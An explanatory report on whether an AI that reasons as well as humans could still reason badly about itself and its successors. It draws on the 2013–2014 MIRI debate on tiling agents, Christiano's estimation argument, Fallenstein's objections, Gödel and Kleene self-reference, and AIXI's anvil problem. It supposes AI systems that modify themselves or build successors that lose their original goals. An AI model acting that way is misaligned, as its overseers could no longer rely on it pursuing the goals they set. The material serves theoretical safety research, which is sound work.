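# Can a general-purpose reasoner reach human-level inference yet be unable to reason about itself?

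## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Reflective reasoning is reasoning about a subject that includes the reasoner. A person reasons reflectively when she asks how far to trust her own memory, as does a program when it estimates how often its answers are wrong. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took an interest in the topic because a capable system may eventually rewrite its own program or build its replacement, and the result would then depend on how well the system reasons about itself and what it builds. Some researchers hold that competence at general inference brings equal competence at reasoning about oneself and one's successors, a view this report calls the parity claim. Others hold that a system can be competent at general inference without being equally competent at reasoning about itself and its successors.

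Suppose a system proves new theorems and forecasts elections, harvests and epidemics as well as an expert in each field. When its users show it a hundred of its own past forecasts and ask how likely each one is to be right, it answers "99 per cent" for good and bad forecasts alike. When they ask it to write a program to take over the forecasting, it writes one but can't tell whether the program is reliable. Could such a system exist, or would whatever makes it good at forecasting elections and epidemics also make it good at judging its own forecasts and programs? *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (Fallenstein, 2014) considers a similar case, in which a system proves fifty interesting theorems and top mathematicians, after a month of review, judge the proofs correct and insightful. Fallenstein doubted that proving the theorems would exercise every kind of reasoning the system needs to design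 successors.

The question took this form in an exchange that ran from 2013 to late 2014, mostly among people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of safe AI. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft paper on research by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The post went up after a workshop in April 2013 and no later than 6 June, the date of one of its comments. Tiling agents are agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, goals included, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The paper found that the most obvious way to build them in formal logic runs into a difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, and offered partial ways around it. One contributor to the discussion allowed that people able to build AI might resolve the difficulty as a side effect of doing something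 else. Paul Christiano, who had attended one of the workshops behind the paper, argued for something close to that in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*: a human-level reasoner would treat its own modification as one more decision under uncertainty. His post bears no date, but Fallenstein's reply appeared on 21 November 2014, so the post is older than that. (Fallenstein cites it under a slightly different title, "Stable self-improvement as a research problem", but answers the same proposal, down to its figure of ten changes that each add 30 per cent to efficiency.)

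### Four abilities under one name

"Reasoning about oneself" covers four abilities, and separating them makes much of the disagreement easier to follow. *Self-description* is representing one's own program or reasoning in a form one can reason about. *Self-prediction* is forecasting one's own answers, actions or success. *Self-trust* is believing that one's own conclusions are reliable enough to act on. *Judging a successor* is assessing a later system that the reasoner builds, or becomes by changing itself.

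A reasoner can have a perfect description of itself and still predict itself badly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. An observer may know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know where the ball will come out, because the mechanism is too complex to work through. They call such an observer logically uncertain, meaning that the answer follows from what the observer knows but the observer has not computed it. A system with a complete copy of its own source code can be logically uncertain about itself. The code determines what the system will conclude next week about a hard problem, but the system may have no way to find out except by doing that week's reasoning.

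A system can just as easily predict its own performance without being able to describe how it works. Suppose it has logged its last thousand chemistry answers, and 820 were right. It can predict that it will get about 82 per cent of the next thousand similar questions right without any representation of the program that produces its answers.

Predicting an answer is also different from trusting it. A system might predict with certainty that it will answer "yes" to a question tomorrow without knowing whether "yes" is correct. Self-trust requires some link between the system's conclusions and the truth, which a prediction of those conclusions doesn't provide.

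A parent faces a further difficulty in judging a successor more intelligent than itself, because it cannot work out what the successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already have all of the successor's answers, and the successor would not be smarter in any useful sense. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning about a smarter agent whose particular actions one cannot compute in advance *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge. They also point out that the difficulty depends heavily on what the successor is for. Existing methods of program verification could establish that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general who has to run a whole war would be a different problem, because the general has far more freedom to devise strategies nobody foresaw. A reasoner might therefore judge simple successors well and complicated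 ones badly.

The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, divides this last ability into three: improving oneself, seeing that an improved system might endanger the original, and aligning the improved system, that is, making it pursue the original's goals. A system may have one of these without the others, and he argues that the order in which they arrive determines whether it will seek to improve itself at all. He expects systems of roughly human ability to recognise the danger but have trouble removing it, since both are true of humans. If he is right, a reasoner could see that it should not trust a successor and still be unable to build one that it should trust.

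Self-modification is not on the list of four, because a system can change itself with hardly any reasoning about itself. A participant in the 2013 discussion gave the example of a chess program that scores positions using a set of weights, checks which weights statistically lead to more wins, and adjusts the weights accordingly. This improves its play, but the program has no representation of itself as a reasoner and does not evaluate whether its way of collecting statistics is sound.

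### Proof, belief and choice

Some researchers study these abilities with formal logic and others with probability. Both approaches rest on a few ideas, each fairly simple on its own.

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, a set of starting statements called *axioms*, and a set of rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A *proof* is a finite list of statements in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a machine can check it. A statement is *provable* in the system if some proof ends with it. Peano arithmetic, the standard example, has axioms about whole numbers, addition and multiplication, and most ordinary facts about whole numbers are provable in it. Logicians can encode statements and proofs as numbers, so "there is a proof of this statement" becomes a claim about numbers, and a system for arithmetic can express claims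 about its own proofs.

A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its denial cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system whose only axiom is "Paris is in Spain" is consistent, since nothing in it contradicts that axiom, but it proves something false. A reasoner that acts only on proofs would fully trust itself if it accepted that whatever it proves is true, which means accepting that it is sound. Gödel showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently powerful consistent system cannot prove even its own consistency, and the Löbian obstacle comes from that family of results.

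*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives a reason for a self-modifying machine to rely on proof, even though people get by without it. If every self-modification carries its own independent chance of disaster, the chances accumulate. At 1 per cent per change, the chance of getting through a hundred changes unharmed is only about 37 per cent. A proof from true axioms does not add a separate risk at each step, but relying on an average score on a set of test problems does. The post concedes that a realistic AI would work very differently from the agents in the paper, but argues that anyone who cannot solve the simple version must be far from solving the real one.

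Most reasoning, by people or machines, is not proof. *Probability* here means a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a reasoner expects something to be true. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it does not cover the observer of the Rube Goldberg machine, who knows the mechanism but still has to guess at the chute. Extending the theory to such cases was an open problem when Soares and Fallenstein wrote.

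*Calibration* is the match between a reasoner's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the claims to which it assigns 70 per cent come true. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts rather than a single one, and a reasoner can be well calibrated on one subject but not on another.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a system might have to decide whether to run a program it has written, where running a working program is worth 100 points, running a faulty one is worth minus 500, and not running it is worth zero. If the system thinks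 the program has a 90 per cent chance of working, it calculates the expected utility of running it as 90 minus 50, or 40 points, and decides to run it. If the true probability is 80 per cent, the expected utility is 80 minus 100, or minus 20 points, and the system should not run it. Overestimating the reliability of its own work by ten percentage points therefore leads the system to the wrong decision, even though the rest of its reasoning is correct.

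### What "unable" could mean

Saying that a reasoner cannot reason about itself could mean that this is impossible in principle, that its design leaves the ability out, or only that it does this worse than other tasks. Each claim needs different evidence, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes addressing different claims.

Showing that something is impossible in principle takes a proof, or something close to one, and the result holds only under its assumptions. Gödel's theorem is one such result. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a simpler limit. An agent that is part of the world must be smaller than the world, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of the whole world, including itself. These limits rule out certain kinds of perfection, namely a proof of one's own consistency or a complete model of one's surroundings. A rough estimate of one's own reliability may still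 be possible, and humans mostly work with rough estimates.

Absence by design, by contrast, means that a reasoner could have the ability, but its makers left it out or put in something that blocks it. A commenter in the 2013 discussion remarked that the usual practice was to build agents that do not reason about their own change over time. Christiano describes a more troubling route. Designers decide, at least implicitly, which patterns of reasoning a system will count as valid. If they omit one that humans accept, the system may treat that pattern as a mistake and design successors that reject it too. The result could be "an effective reasoner but which is not able to reason about its own behavior". Christiano raises this possibility in order to dispute it. A single working example would show that absence by design is possible, but it would have to be a general-purpose reasoner, one that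 draws sound conclusions across subjects for which its makers did not specially prepare it. A calculator's lack of a self-model is therefore not evidence against the parity claim.

The modest version is that the reasoner can reason about itself, but less well than it reasons in general. Only measurement can settle whether this is so, and a general test may miss the shortfall. Suppose a system makes 10,000 forecasts, all at 70 per cent confidence, and 100 of them concern its own behaviour. If 70 per cent of the other forecasts come true but only 20 per cent of those about itself do, the overall figure is 69.5 per cent, and an examiner who looked only at that figure would call the system well calibrated.

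That example also shows that "human-level" is ambiguous. Christiano uses a strict standard, under which the system must estimate any particular empirical or mathematical quantity as well as a human does. This includes quantities that concern the system itself, so the imagined forecaster fails the standard and is not a counterexample to his claim. If "human-level" instead means matching people on a broad selection of tasks, the forecaster passes, and the parity claim becomes a guess about which abilities occur together in real systems, which could be false. The answer therefore depends largely on whether anyone could know that a system meets the stricter standard without first testing how it reasons about itself.

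There is less dispute about the ideal case. Soares and Fallenstein grant in a footnote that an agent which reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about building successors. They still want a separate check on that reasoning, because human reasoning is fallible and a mistake here could have very serious consequences. A human-level reasoner is far from perfect, and their concession leaves open whether its mistakes would be spread evenly across subjects or concentrated in its reasoning about itself.

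## The argument that good general reasoning includes reasoning about oneself

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano gives the most direct argument for the parity claim. Stable self-improvement is the problem of building an agent that pursues some goal, is willing to modify itself, and will very probably pursue the same goal afterwards. Christiano took this to be a main focus of MIRI's work. He accepted that reasoning about oneself raises open philosophical questions, but he expected a human-level reasoner to handle its own modification correctly without special preparation. If he is right, researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and they can safely leave any unsolved part to the AI itself.

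### The estimation argument

The argument starts with an agent, A, that meets Christiano's strict standard for a human-level reasoner, which requires its estimate of any particular empirical or mathematical quantity to be as good as ours. A also shares our values, so one utility function, U, describes its preferences and ours.

Now A considers an outcome in which another agent, B, exists. B might be a new AI that A is thinking of building, or A itself after some further observations. The amount of U to expect if B exists is an empirical quantity, like next year's wheat harvest. By the first premise, A estimates it as well as we do, so A won't predictably overestimate or underestimate it. If B also pursues U, A will understand that B's existence tends to increase U. A will therefore give B's existence the right weight when choosing what to do.

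An example with invented numbers illustrates such a choice. A assigns 0 points to carrying on as it is, 200 to a successor that keeps A's goal, and minus 1,000 to one that loses it. Either successor would be more capable than A, but the second would use that capability to pursue something else. A can build B immediately or test it first, which subtracts 20 points. The test detects four out of five faulty successors and never rejects a good one, and A discards any successor that fails. A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to keep the goal.

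| Chance that B keeps the goal | Carry on as A | Build B at once | Test B first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −400 | −20 | Carry on as A |
| 90% | 0 | 80 | 140 | Test B first |
| 99% | 0 | 188 | 176 | Build B at once |

If B has a 90 per cent chance of working, building it at once is worth 180 points for the likely success minus 100 for the possible failure. Testing first cuts the chance of a faulty successor from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, which reduces the expected loss from 100 points to 20, but the test itself subtracts 20 points. If B has a 99 per cent chance of working, the test subtracts more points than it saves.

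A needs no separate rule telling it to be careful, because its estimates and its values already determine how careful to be. Christiano makes this point in reply to the worry that an AI might be careless when it designs a successor. If its beliefs are well calibrated and it shares our values, it will make the appropriate trade-offs between reliability and efficiency. (Whether a long series of changes demands more confidence than anyone could reach is a separate dispute.)

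A can choose badly if its probability estimate is wrong. If it assigns 99 per cent when the right figure is 50, it builds B at once, expecting to gain 188 points when it should expect to lose 400. The argument therefore depends on A not making such errors predictably. This follows from the assumption that A's estimates are as good as ours, because if we could foresee that A's 99 per cent was far too high, our own estimate would be better than A's.

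This rules out only the errors we could foresee. If people are too optimistic about new software and A is too optimistic in the same way, they will find nothing wrong with A's 99 per cent. A human-level reasoner in Christiano's sense judges its successors no worse than we would, but it might still judge them badly.

### How much the first premise assumes

The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but it depends almost entirely on the first. That premise covers "any particular quantity", which includes facts about A and B, so the parity claim follows almost by definition. Similarly, a doctor who can diagnose any illness in any person as well as a specialist can diagnose her own as well as a specialist. But if we know only that she did well with her last thousand patients, we can't be sure how well she would diagnose herself.

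For real systems, it matters whether the competence people have observed on other subjects carries over to these quantities. Fallenstein's reply to Christiano focused on this question. Fallenstein had not considered the estimation argument before and accepted it, but still doubted whether a system's builders could have good reason to believe that the system satisfied the premises, and in particular that it would reason properly about surprising problems on which nobody had tested it.

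Fallenstein gave two examples of reasoning that a test made up of theorems would miss. One is an *ontological crisis*, in which a reasoner discovers that the concepts in which it states its goals do not match the world. A missionary whose aim is to save souls would face one if he came to believe there were no souls. The other is giving up a *Cartesian boundary*, the assumption that the reasoner stands outside the world it reasons about. A system that gives this up has to treat its own hardware as one more object that can break or be altered. Fallenstein also worried about errors too rare to turn up in testing and errors that a system would make only after hearing a smarter successor's ideas.

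A commenter on Fallenstein's post replied that predicting the world well includes predicting the AIs one runs. The commenter conceded that a system might predict well in some contexts and badly in others, and that this could be especially harmful here, but did not think it especially likely. The two sides agreed about what could go wrong but disagreed about how likely it was and how far ordinary methods could prevent it.

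Ordinary planning involves a good deal of reasoning about oneself, which gives some reason to expect that a competent general reasoner can also reason about itself. One participant in the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* expected a sophisticated agent to seek information because it believed the information would lead it to better decisions. An agent considering whether to pay for a weather forecast, for example, has to predict what it will do if the forecast is for rain and what it will do if it is for sun, and judge whether those decisions would be better than the one it would make now. This takes self-prediction and a little self-trust. A system that lacked both would probably plan badly on every subject, so good planning is evidence that a system has them.

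The evidence is weaker if the designers have built in a rule that information is worth having, though the same participant thought this alternative less robust. A system with this rule buys the forecast without predicting its own behaviour. Its plans may look sensible for years, until it faces a choice the rule doesn't cover, such as whether to accept a change in how it draws conclusions from forecasts.

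A reasoner whose estimates are right on average can also be too optimistic about the option it chooses. Suppose that A considers ten designs, each with an 80 per cent chance of keeping the goal, and that each of its estimates is equally likely to be ten percentage points too high or ten too low. A picks the design with the highest estimate, which will be 90 per cent unless all ten estimates are too low, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand. If A then builds the design without testing it, it expects to gain 80 points, but at the true odds the expected result is a loss of 40.

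Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A reasoner that knows about it can correct for it by trusting its highest estimates less, and Christiano's premise requires A to do this at least as well as humans do. Testing only A's average accuracy on questions other people chose would not show whether A makes this correction.

### When designers leave out a pattern of reasoning

A system could also reason well about other subjects but badly about itself because its designers made a mistake. Christiano considers the case, mentioned earlier, in which they leave out a pattern of reasoning that humans accept. Suppose they build a system that accepts a conclusion only after checking every step, and they omit the pattern "this process has usually been right, so its next conclusion is probably right". In chemistry or number theory, the omission does little except slow the system down, since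 it can go through the steps again. The omission does far more harm when the system has to judge a successor, because nobody can check reasoning that hasn't happened yet. The system finds no support for any of the successor's future conclusions, so it can't tell a reliable successor from an unreliable one.

Its successors would inherit the gap, and better hardware or more data would not help if every generation regarded the repair as a fault.

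Christiano doubts this because a reasoner that wants to make correct predictions will tend to accept, at least provisionally, whatever patterns of reasoning lead to them. He thinks this applies to the laws of arithmetic as much as to the laws of nature. A reasoner that started with no opinion about addition could notice that two baskets of 30 apples always make a pile of 60, and come to rely on addition for the same reason it relies on gravity. As evidence that humans work this way, he points to the history of logic and mathematics, in which people argued over rules of reasoning and developed them to fit the facts. He adds that even if human brains come with some rules of logic already in place, natural selection put them there without reasoning logically.

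Christiano's reply is easy to apply to the system that checks every step. Suppose the system begins with 10 per cent confidence that the missing pattern is reliable, meaning right nine times out of ten, and 90 per cent confidence that it is no better than a coin toss. The system then looks at how some of its unchecked conclusions turned out. If nine of the first ten were right, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, raises its confidence in the pattern to about 82 per cent. If 18 of the first 20 were right, its confidence rises above 99 per cent. The system has then corrected its designers' omission and can apply the pattern to its successors.

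This depends on the system initially giving the pattern some chance of being reliable, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Christiano could answer that a system so rigid would not be an effective reasoner. That is a good answer for a pattern that matters in many subjects, because the system would make bad predictions in all of them and its makers would notice. But a pattern might matter only when a reasoner thinks about itself or about something smarter than itself. The rigidity would then do no harm in the system's other work, so nothing there would reveal it.

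The repair also needs several past cases to learn from. A single success raises the system's confidence in the pattern only from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent. The system may have very few cases to draw on when it makes decisions about successors, and it may have none for the most important decisions. Fallenstein raised this problem about an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid series of improvements in which each AI designs a more capable one. Nobody can observe many intelligence explosions to learn how often they go well.

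A participant in the 2013 discussion compared self-modification to taking drugs. People have mostly learned which drugs are safe by trial and error, noticing that coffee drinkers do well and crack users do badly, but that doesn't help with a drug nobody has taken. Some mistakes also remove the wish to correct them. Someone might take a pill that cures his depression by making him unable to want anything, and then not want to undo it. Similarly, a reasoner that damaged its own goals or standards could receive its one piece of feedback but no longer treat the result as a mistake.

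A reasoner can get round some of this by practising on smaller cases. It can write thousands of short programs, predict which will fail, and run them to find out. It can also study other people's software projects and learn how often its own past judgements were right. Christiano thinks that humans have no built-in axiom saying their own beliefs are true, and that they trust themselves, so far as they do, because they have observed that they are trustworthy. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgement much like a wise peer's opinion, as evidence that might be strong but that new considerations can overturn.

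The comparison with peers also raises again the question of whether success in one kind of case carries over to another. A friend who has been right about a hundred restaurants may be a poor guide to surgeons. Similarly, a record of judging short programs correctly is good evidence that a reasoner will judge the next short program correctly, but weaker evidence that it will correctly judge a successor that can find strategies its maker would never think of. Adding more short programs to the record would not make the two cases more alike. Humans face the same difficulty, so a reasoner that generalises from small cases to large ones as well as they do still counts as human-level. But success on small cases cannot establish that it generalises that well.

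Christiano concedes that it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, and what exactly it knows once it has learned this. He suspects that anyone who builds a human-level reasoner will have to answer these questions first, in which case the finished system would already be able to learn what to trust. This is a guess about how AI will be developed, and it would be wrong if developers could build a capable system without understanding how it learns to trust anything. Later researchers have proved some formal results about self-trust learned from experience.

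### Two arguments from evolution

At the time of the exchange, humans were the only example of a general-purpose reasoner, so one could not compare many kinds and count how many reason well about themselves. Two arguments instead try to draw a general lesson from how humans came about.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead made the first argument in the 2013 discussion. He was responding to the Löbian obstacle, which makes it hard for an agent that acts only on proofs to approve a successor that relies on proofs as strong as its own. Beckstead argued that genetic and cultural evolution produced humans, who change their own ways of thinking without meeting this obstacle, and that evolution probably did so through fairly simple kinds of search, with no deep mathematical insight. By analogy, ordinary AI development should also produce agents that avoid the obstacle, whether or not anyone takes special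 precautions.

Beckstead gave everyday examples. People pick up new mental habits, such as not making certain decisions while angry, and can conclude that the habit is an improvement. A forecaster who works with a computer can rewrite its program and expect that together they will predict the weather better. If we regard the forecaster and the computer as one system, that system has improved itself, and no theorem of logic prevented it from doing so.

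Other participants questioned whether humans have overcome the obstacle or have just never met it. Humans cannot read the low-level procedures by which their brains form beliefs, let alone edit them, so they have never had to decide whether to approve a complete rewrite. One participant thought rewriting the weather program was more like education than like taking a new drug, because it doesn't change how the forecaster makes decisions. Another objected that humans can't keep their values fixed while they change themselves, which is the ability the research was about. Beckstead's examples therefore show that a general reasoner can make modest judgements about modest changes to itself, but they are weaker evidence of how it would judge a successor with a redesigned mind.

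A participant who worked on a probabilistic version of the problem replied that evolution also produced humans who reason well without any formal system of logic. By Beckstead's argument, someone could therefore have concluded that formalising mathematical reasoning was a waste of time. The participant thought such an objection would have counted against some of the most compelling developments in the history of mathematics.

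Beckstead did not accept the comparison. He thought evolution's success with humans suggests that AI developers will also get past the obstacle, but not that their systems will do so the way humans do. Humans manage without formal logic, but AI systems might well need it, so his argument allows that formal logic could be useful in building AI. He claimed only that either nobody would need a solution to the obstacle or developers would find one in the ordinary course of their work.

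By the end of this exchange, the two no longer disagreed about the parity claim. The other participant's best guess was that understanding reasoning well is necessary for building powerful agents, which is close to Beckstead's position. The worry was that it might not be. People who had never heard of proof or probability could perhaps build a working neural network by trial and error, but they would be worse at predicting what a very powerful one would do. The comparison with logic is therefore a good argument for studying reflective reasoning, but gives little reason to think that a capable system would lack it.

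Few people have taken up that study since. *seeking collaborators*, a later appeal for help with research on tiling agents, describes the results as still very theoretical, and its writer knew of no other earlier contributor still working on the topic. Meanwhile, AI systems have become far more capable without a finished theory of this kind. This is roughly the situation that worried Beckstead's opponent, though it doesn't show how well those systems reason about themselves.

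Fallenstein set out the second argument from evolution as a possible objection to the doubts described above. Fallenstein thought an AI would need to reason about mathematical philosophy to design its successors. Natural selection clearly did not favour our ancestors for this skill, but humans have some of it, so it must be a side effect of adaptations for general intelligence. It would be a remarkable coincidence if only a few kinds of general intelligence had this side effect and humans happened to have one of them, so most kinds should have it. If a system reasons as convincingly as a very clever person on a wide variety of problems, we have as much reason to trust it with strange new ones as we have to trust the person.

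Fallenstein answered that natural selection is much better than human engineers at producing robust systems, which keep working in conditions that nothing prepared them for. Animals live in cities, and trees survive holes in their trunks. People have also moved into environments very unlike those of their ancestors and generally found something reasonable to do there. This may be because selection favoured robust reasoning as well as general intelligence. If so, human skill at unfamiliar kinds of philosophy depends on both, and an AI that scored well on every test could have general intelligence without robust reasoning.

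This weakens the second argument by giving another explanation of the same facts. AI systems may still be robust, since developers could also select for robustness, for example by training a system on widely varied problems. They would find it harder to select for good behaviour in situations they had not thought of. Natural selection did not depend on anyone foreseeing the situations, because the environment changed and the animals that could not cope died out.

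The side-effect argument has another weakness when applied to self-knowledge. It requires that selection did not directly favour the skill, which is plausible for mathematical philosophy but less plausible for estimating how far to trust one's own memory or predicting what one will do when frightened. Both abilities would have been useful to an animal that lived in groups and planned hunts. If selection favoured them directly, humans have them for a reason that need not apply to a machine, and the human case is not evidence that general intelligence alone produces them.

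Both arguments also assume that evolution and AI development are similar enough for one to be a guide to the other. Pope rejects this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He was arguing against a different prediction, that AI capabilities will make a sudden leap, but his objection is general. Evolution searches over ways of learning. Each brain starts from scratch, goes through billions of learning steps, and dies before evolution takes its next step. Developers do not train AI systems like this, so Pope considers the origin of human abilities a very bad basis for predicting which abilities AI training will produce. Anyone who agrees with him should give little weight to either argument from evolution, and should not treat the robustness of animals and trees as evidence that trained systems will be fragile.

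## How a reasoner can describe itself, and designs that cannot

Evolution is an uncertain guide to which abilities occur together in machines, and mathematics is a better one, at least for self-description. In the 1930s, logicians showed that any system general enough to do arithmetic or run arbitrary programs can refer to itself. Their results don't guarantee that the system will predict itself well, and some designs leave the reasoner out of its own model of the world.

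### Sentences and programs that refer to themselves

The language of arithmetic has terms for numbers and for operations such as addition, but none for formulas or proofs. Kurt Gödel solved this by giving every formula a number. Suppose "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2, so the formula "0 = 0" has the codes 1, 2, 1. Raising the first three primes to those powers and multiplying the results gives a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone who knows the codes can turn 90 back into "0 = 0". A proof is a list of formulas, and it gets a number in the same way. Since checking a proof is mechanical, "list number p is a proof of formula number n" is a relation between two numbers, and arithmetic can express it just as it can express "p is divisible by n".

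The *diagonal lemma* goes further. For any property F of numbers that the system can express, there is a sentence G for which the system can prove "G if and only if the number of G has property F". If F is the property of being even, G amounts to the claim that its own number is even.

The construction of G uses formulas that contain a blank, such as "__ is even". Each formula has a number, and that number can fill the formula's own blank. Let D, whose number is d, be the formula "filling the blank in formula number __ with that formula's number gives a sentence whose number has property F". Filling D's blank with d gives G. G is therefore a claim about the sentence made by filling D's blank with d, which is G itself.

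Stephen Kleene proved the corresponding result for programs, the *recursion theorem*, which says that a programmer can write any program so that it uses its own text. For any program f that takes the text of a program and another input x, there is a program e that takes only x and does what f would do with e's text and x, so that e(x) = f(e, x). For example, if someone can write a program that counts the errors in any program, they can also write one that counts its own errors.

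The following program, in the language Python, prints its own text.

```
t = 't = {!r}\nprint(t.format(t))'
print(t.format(t))
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name `t`. The template contains `t = `, a blank written as `{!r}`, a line break written as `\n`, and the program's second line. The second line fills the blank with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The output begins with `t = ` and the quoted template, which is the program's first line, and continues on a new line with the program's second line. The program never opens the file that contains it.

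A program built this way can do more with its text than print it. The next program stores its own text under the name `me` and counts the characters.

```
t = 't = {!r}\nme = t.format(t)\nprint(len(me))'
me = t.format(t)
print(len(me))
```

It prints 80, its own length including the two line breaks. A longer program could search `me` for errors or estimate how much memory it needs.

The trick needs only the ability to store text and fill in a blank, which every general-purpose programming language has. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) relies on a related fact: *universal* systems, those that can carry out any computation, can all simulate one another. A reasoner that can work through any program it receives can therefore work through its own.

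No law of logic stops a general reasoner from having a description of itself, which rules out one way the parity claim could have been false. But the recursion theorem guarantees only that a self-describing version of each program exists, and a particular system may not be that version. It may need a copy of its program from its makers, who could easily provide one or leave it out. Even a copy may not help much, because the program of a large neural network consists mostly of billions of numbers set by training, and a system could hold all of them without being able to tell what they do.

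### What a self-description leaves out

A reasoner can have its complete program but not a complete, up-to-date record of its own thinking. The program's text stays the same, and the program can rebuild it from a template when needed. The contents of its memory change at every step. An agent that tried to keep a literal copy of everything in its memory would run out of room, because the copy would have to include a copy of itself, and so on. The two short programs are therefore consistent with the remark in *Embedded Agency* that an agent can't fit inside its own head.

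A system that has its own program can try to predict itself by simulating itself step by step, but the simulation has to go through every step of the original work, and it will usually take longer because each simulated step takes several real ones. If the simulation is part of how the system answers questions, it never ends, because the simulated system starts a simulation of its own, and so on. *Embedded Agency* describes the same endless loop between two agents that each run the other's program to predict what the other will do.

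It is sometimes possible to predict a program's answer without running it. If a program spends an hour on a calculation and then multiplies the result by zero, anyone who reads it to the end can predict its answer in seconds. But no shortcut works for every program. By the recursion theorem, for any method of prediction, someone can write a program that applies the method to its own text, waits for the forecast, and gives the opposite yes-or-no answer. The method then either makes a wrong forecast or never makes one, in which case the program never answers.

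*Embedded Agency* gives a similar example about a map. Someone wants to accurately map a road still under construction, but the builders will look at the map and build the road to prove it wrong. A map can be accurate only if the builders never see it. Similarly, an outsider with a copy of the contrary program could correctly predict its answer, provided the program had no access to the forecast.

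This is a case of a system that others can predict but that can't predict itself. It does little to weaken the parity claim, because people are in the same position. A woman who has resolved to do the opposite of whatever she predicts can't predict what she will do, but a friend who knows of her resolution and can guess her prediction may be able to. The difficulty also arises only when the forecast influences the outcome, so it doesn't prevent a system from estimating how many of its forecasts last year were right.

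Randomness removes some of these paradoxes. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both want to win cannot both predict each other's moves perfectly. But if each picks among the three moves at random, with equal probability, each can know the other's probabilities without being able to exploit them. Likewise, a program that answers by tossing a coin can correctly predict that it has a 50 per cent chance of saying "yes".

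An agent that correctly predicts its own choice can have trouble evaluating the alternatives. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that wants only money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose it studies its own program and becomes certain that it will take the ten. To compare its options, it still needs to know how much it would get if it took the five. The standard formula divides the probability that it takes the five and gets a certain amount by the probability that it takes the five. Both are zero, so the result is undefined. A commander who reads his own battle plan can still ask what would happen if he attacked from the other side, but nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how a machine with perfect knowledge of its own behaviour should do this.

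### An ideal reasoner with no place for itself

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that take its actions as input and produce observations and rewards. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so a 13-bit program starts with an eighth of the weight of a 10-bit one. AIXI drops the programs whose output doesn't match what it has received. It then calculates how much reward each possible plan would bring on average under the remaining programs, and takes the first action of the best plan.

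In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his own account of the theory, Hutter assumes only that the environment follows a computable probability distribution, meaning one that a program could calculate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the Legg-Hutter score, a measure of intelligence based on the same idea. An agent's score is the reward it can expect on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. By definition, no agent can score higher than AIXI.

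Nobody can run AIXI, since it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Some quantities that no program can calculate are still *limit computable*, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI's choices are not even limit computable. They also showed that, for any chosen margin, there is a version of AIXI that comes within that margin of the best expected reward and whose choices are limit computable.

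All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them describes a world with AIXI in it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that none of them describes a world with a second AIXI in it either. If two AIXIs met, neither would have its true environment among its hypotheses.

AIXI could still predict a good deal about such a world. *Embedded Agency* notes that AIXI's predictions can be only a limited amount worse than those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like. If some program could forecast the second AIXI's behaviour reasonably well, AIXI would learn to do about as well. However, the proofs that AIXI *acts* well assume that one of its hypotheses is true.

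AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, is still too large to be one of its own hypotheses. It considers only programs up to a length l that take at most t steps in each cycle. A dialogue between a defender and a critic of AIXI, *the problem with aixi*, points out that AIXItl itself is of the order of t × 2^l in size. If l is only 1,000 bits, 2^l has 302 digits.

The way AIXI connects to the world also excludes it from its own hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only by pressing buttons. Nothing in the game can change how the player makes decisions. AIXI's hypotheses likewise take its actions as input from outside, and none of them represents those actions as the output of a machine that something in the world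 might damage.

### The anvil problem

Critics illustrate the danger with a robot controlled by AIXI that might drop an anvil on the computer running AIXI to see what happens. AIXI might predict that the camera would go dark, or that interesting new observations would begin. It could not predict that crushing the computer would end its own decision-making. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* counted AIXI as progress partly because it let critics state objections like this one formally.

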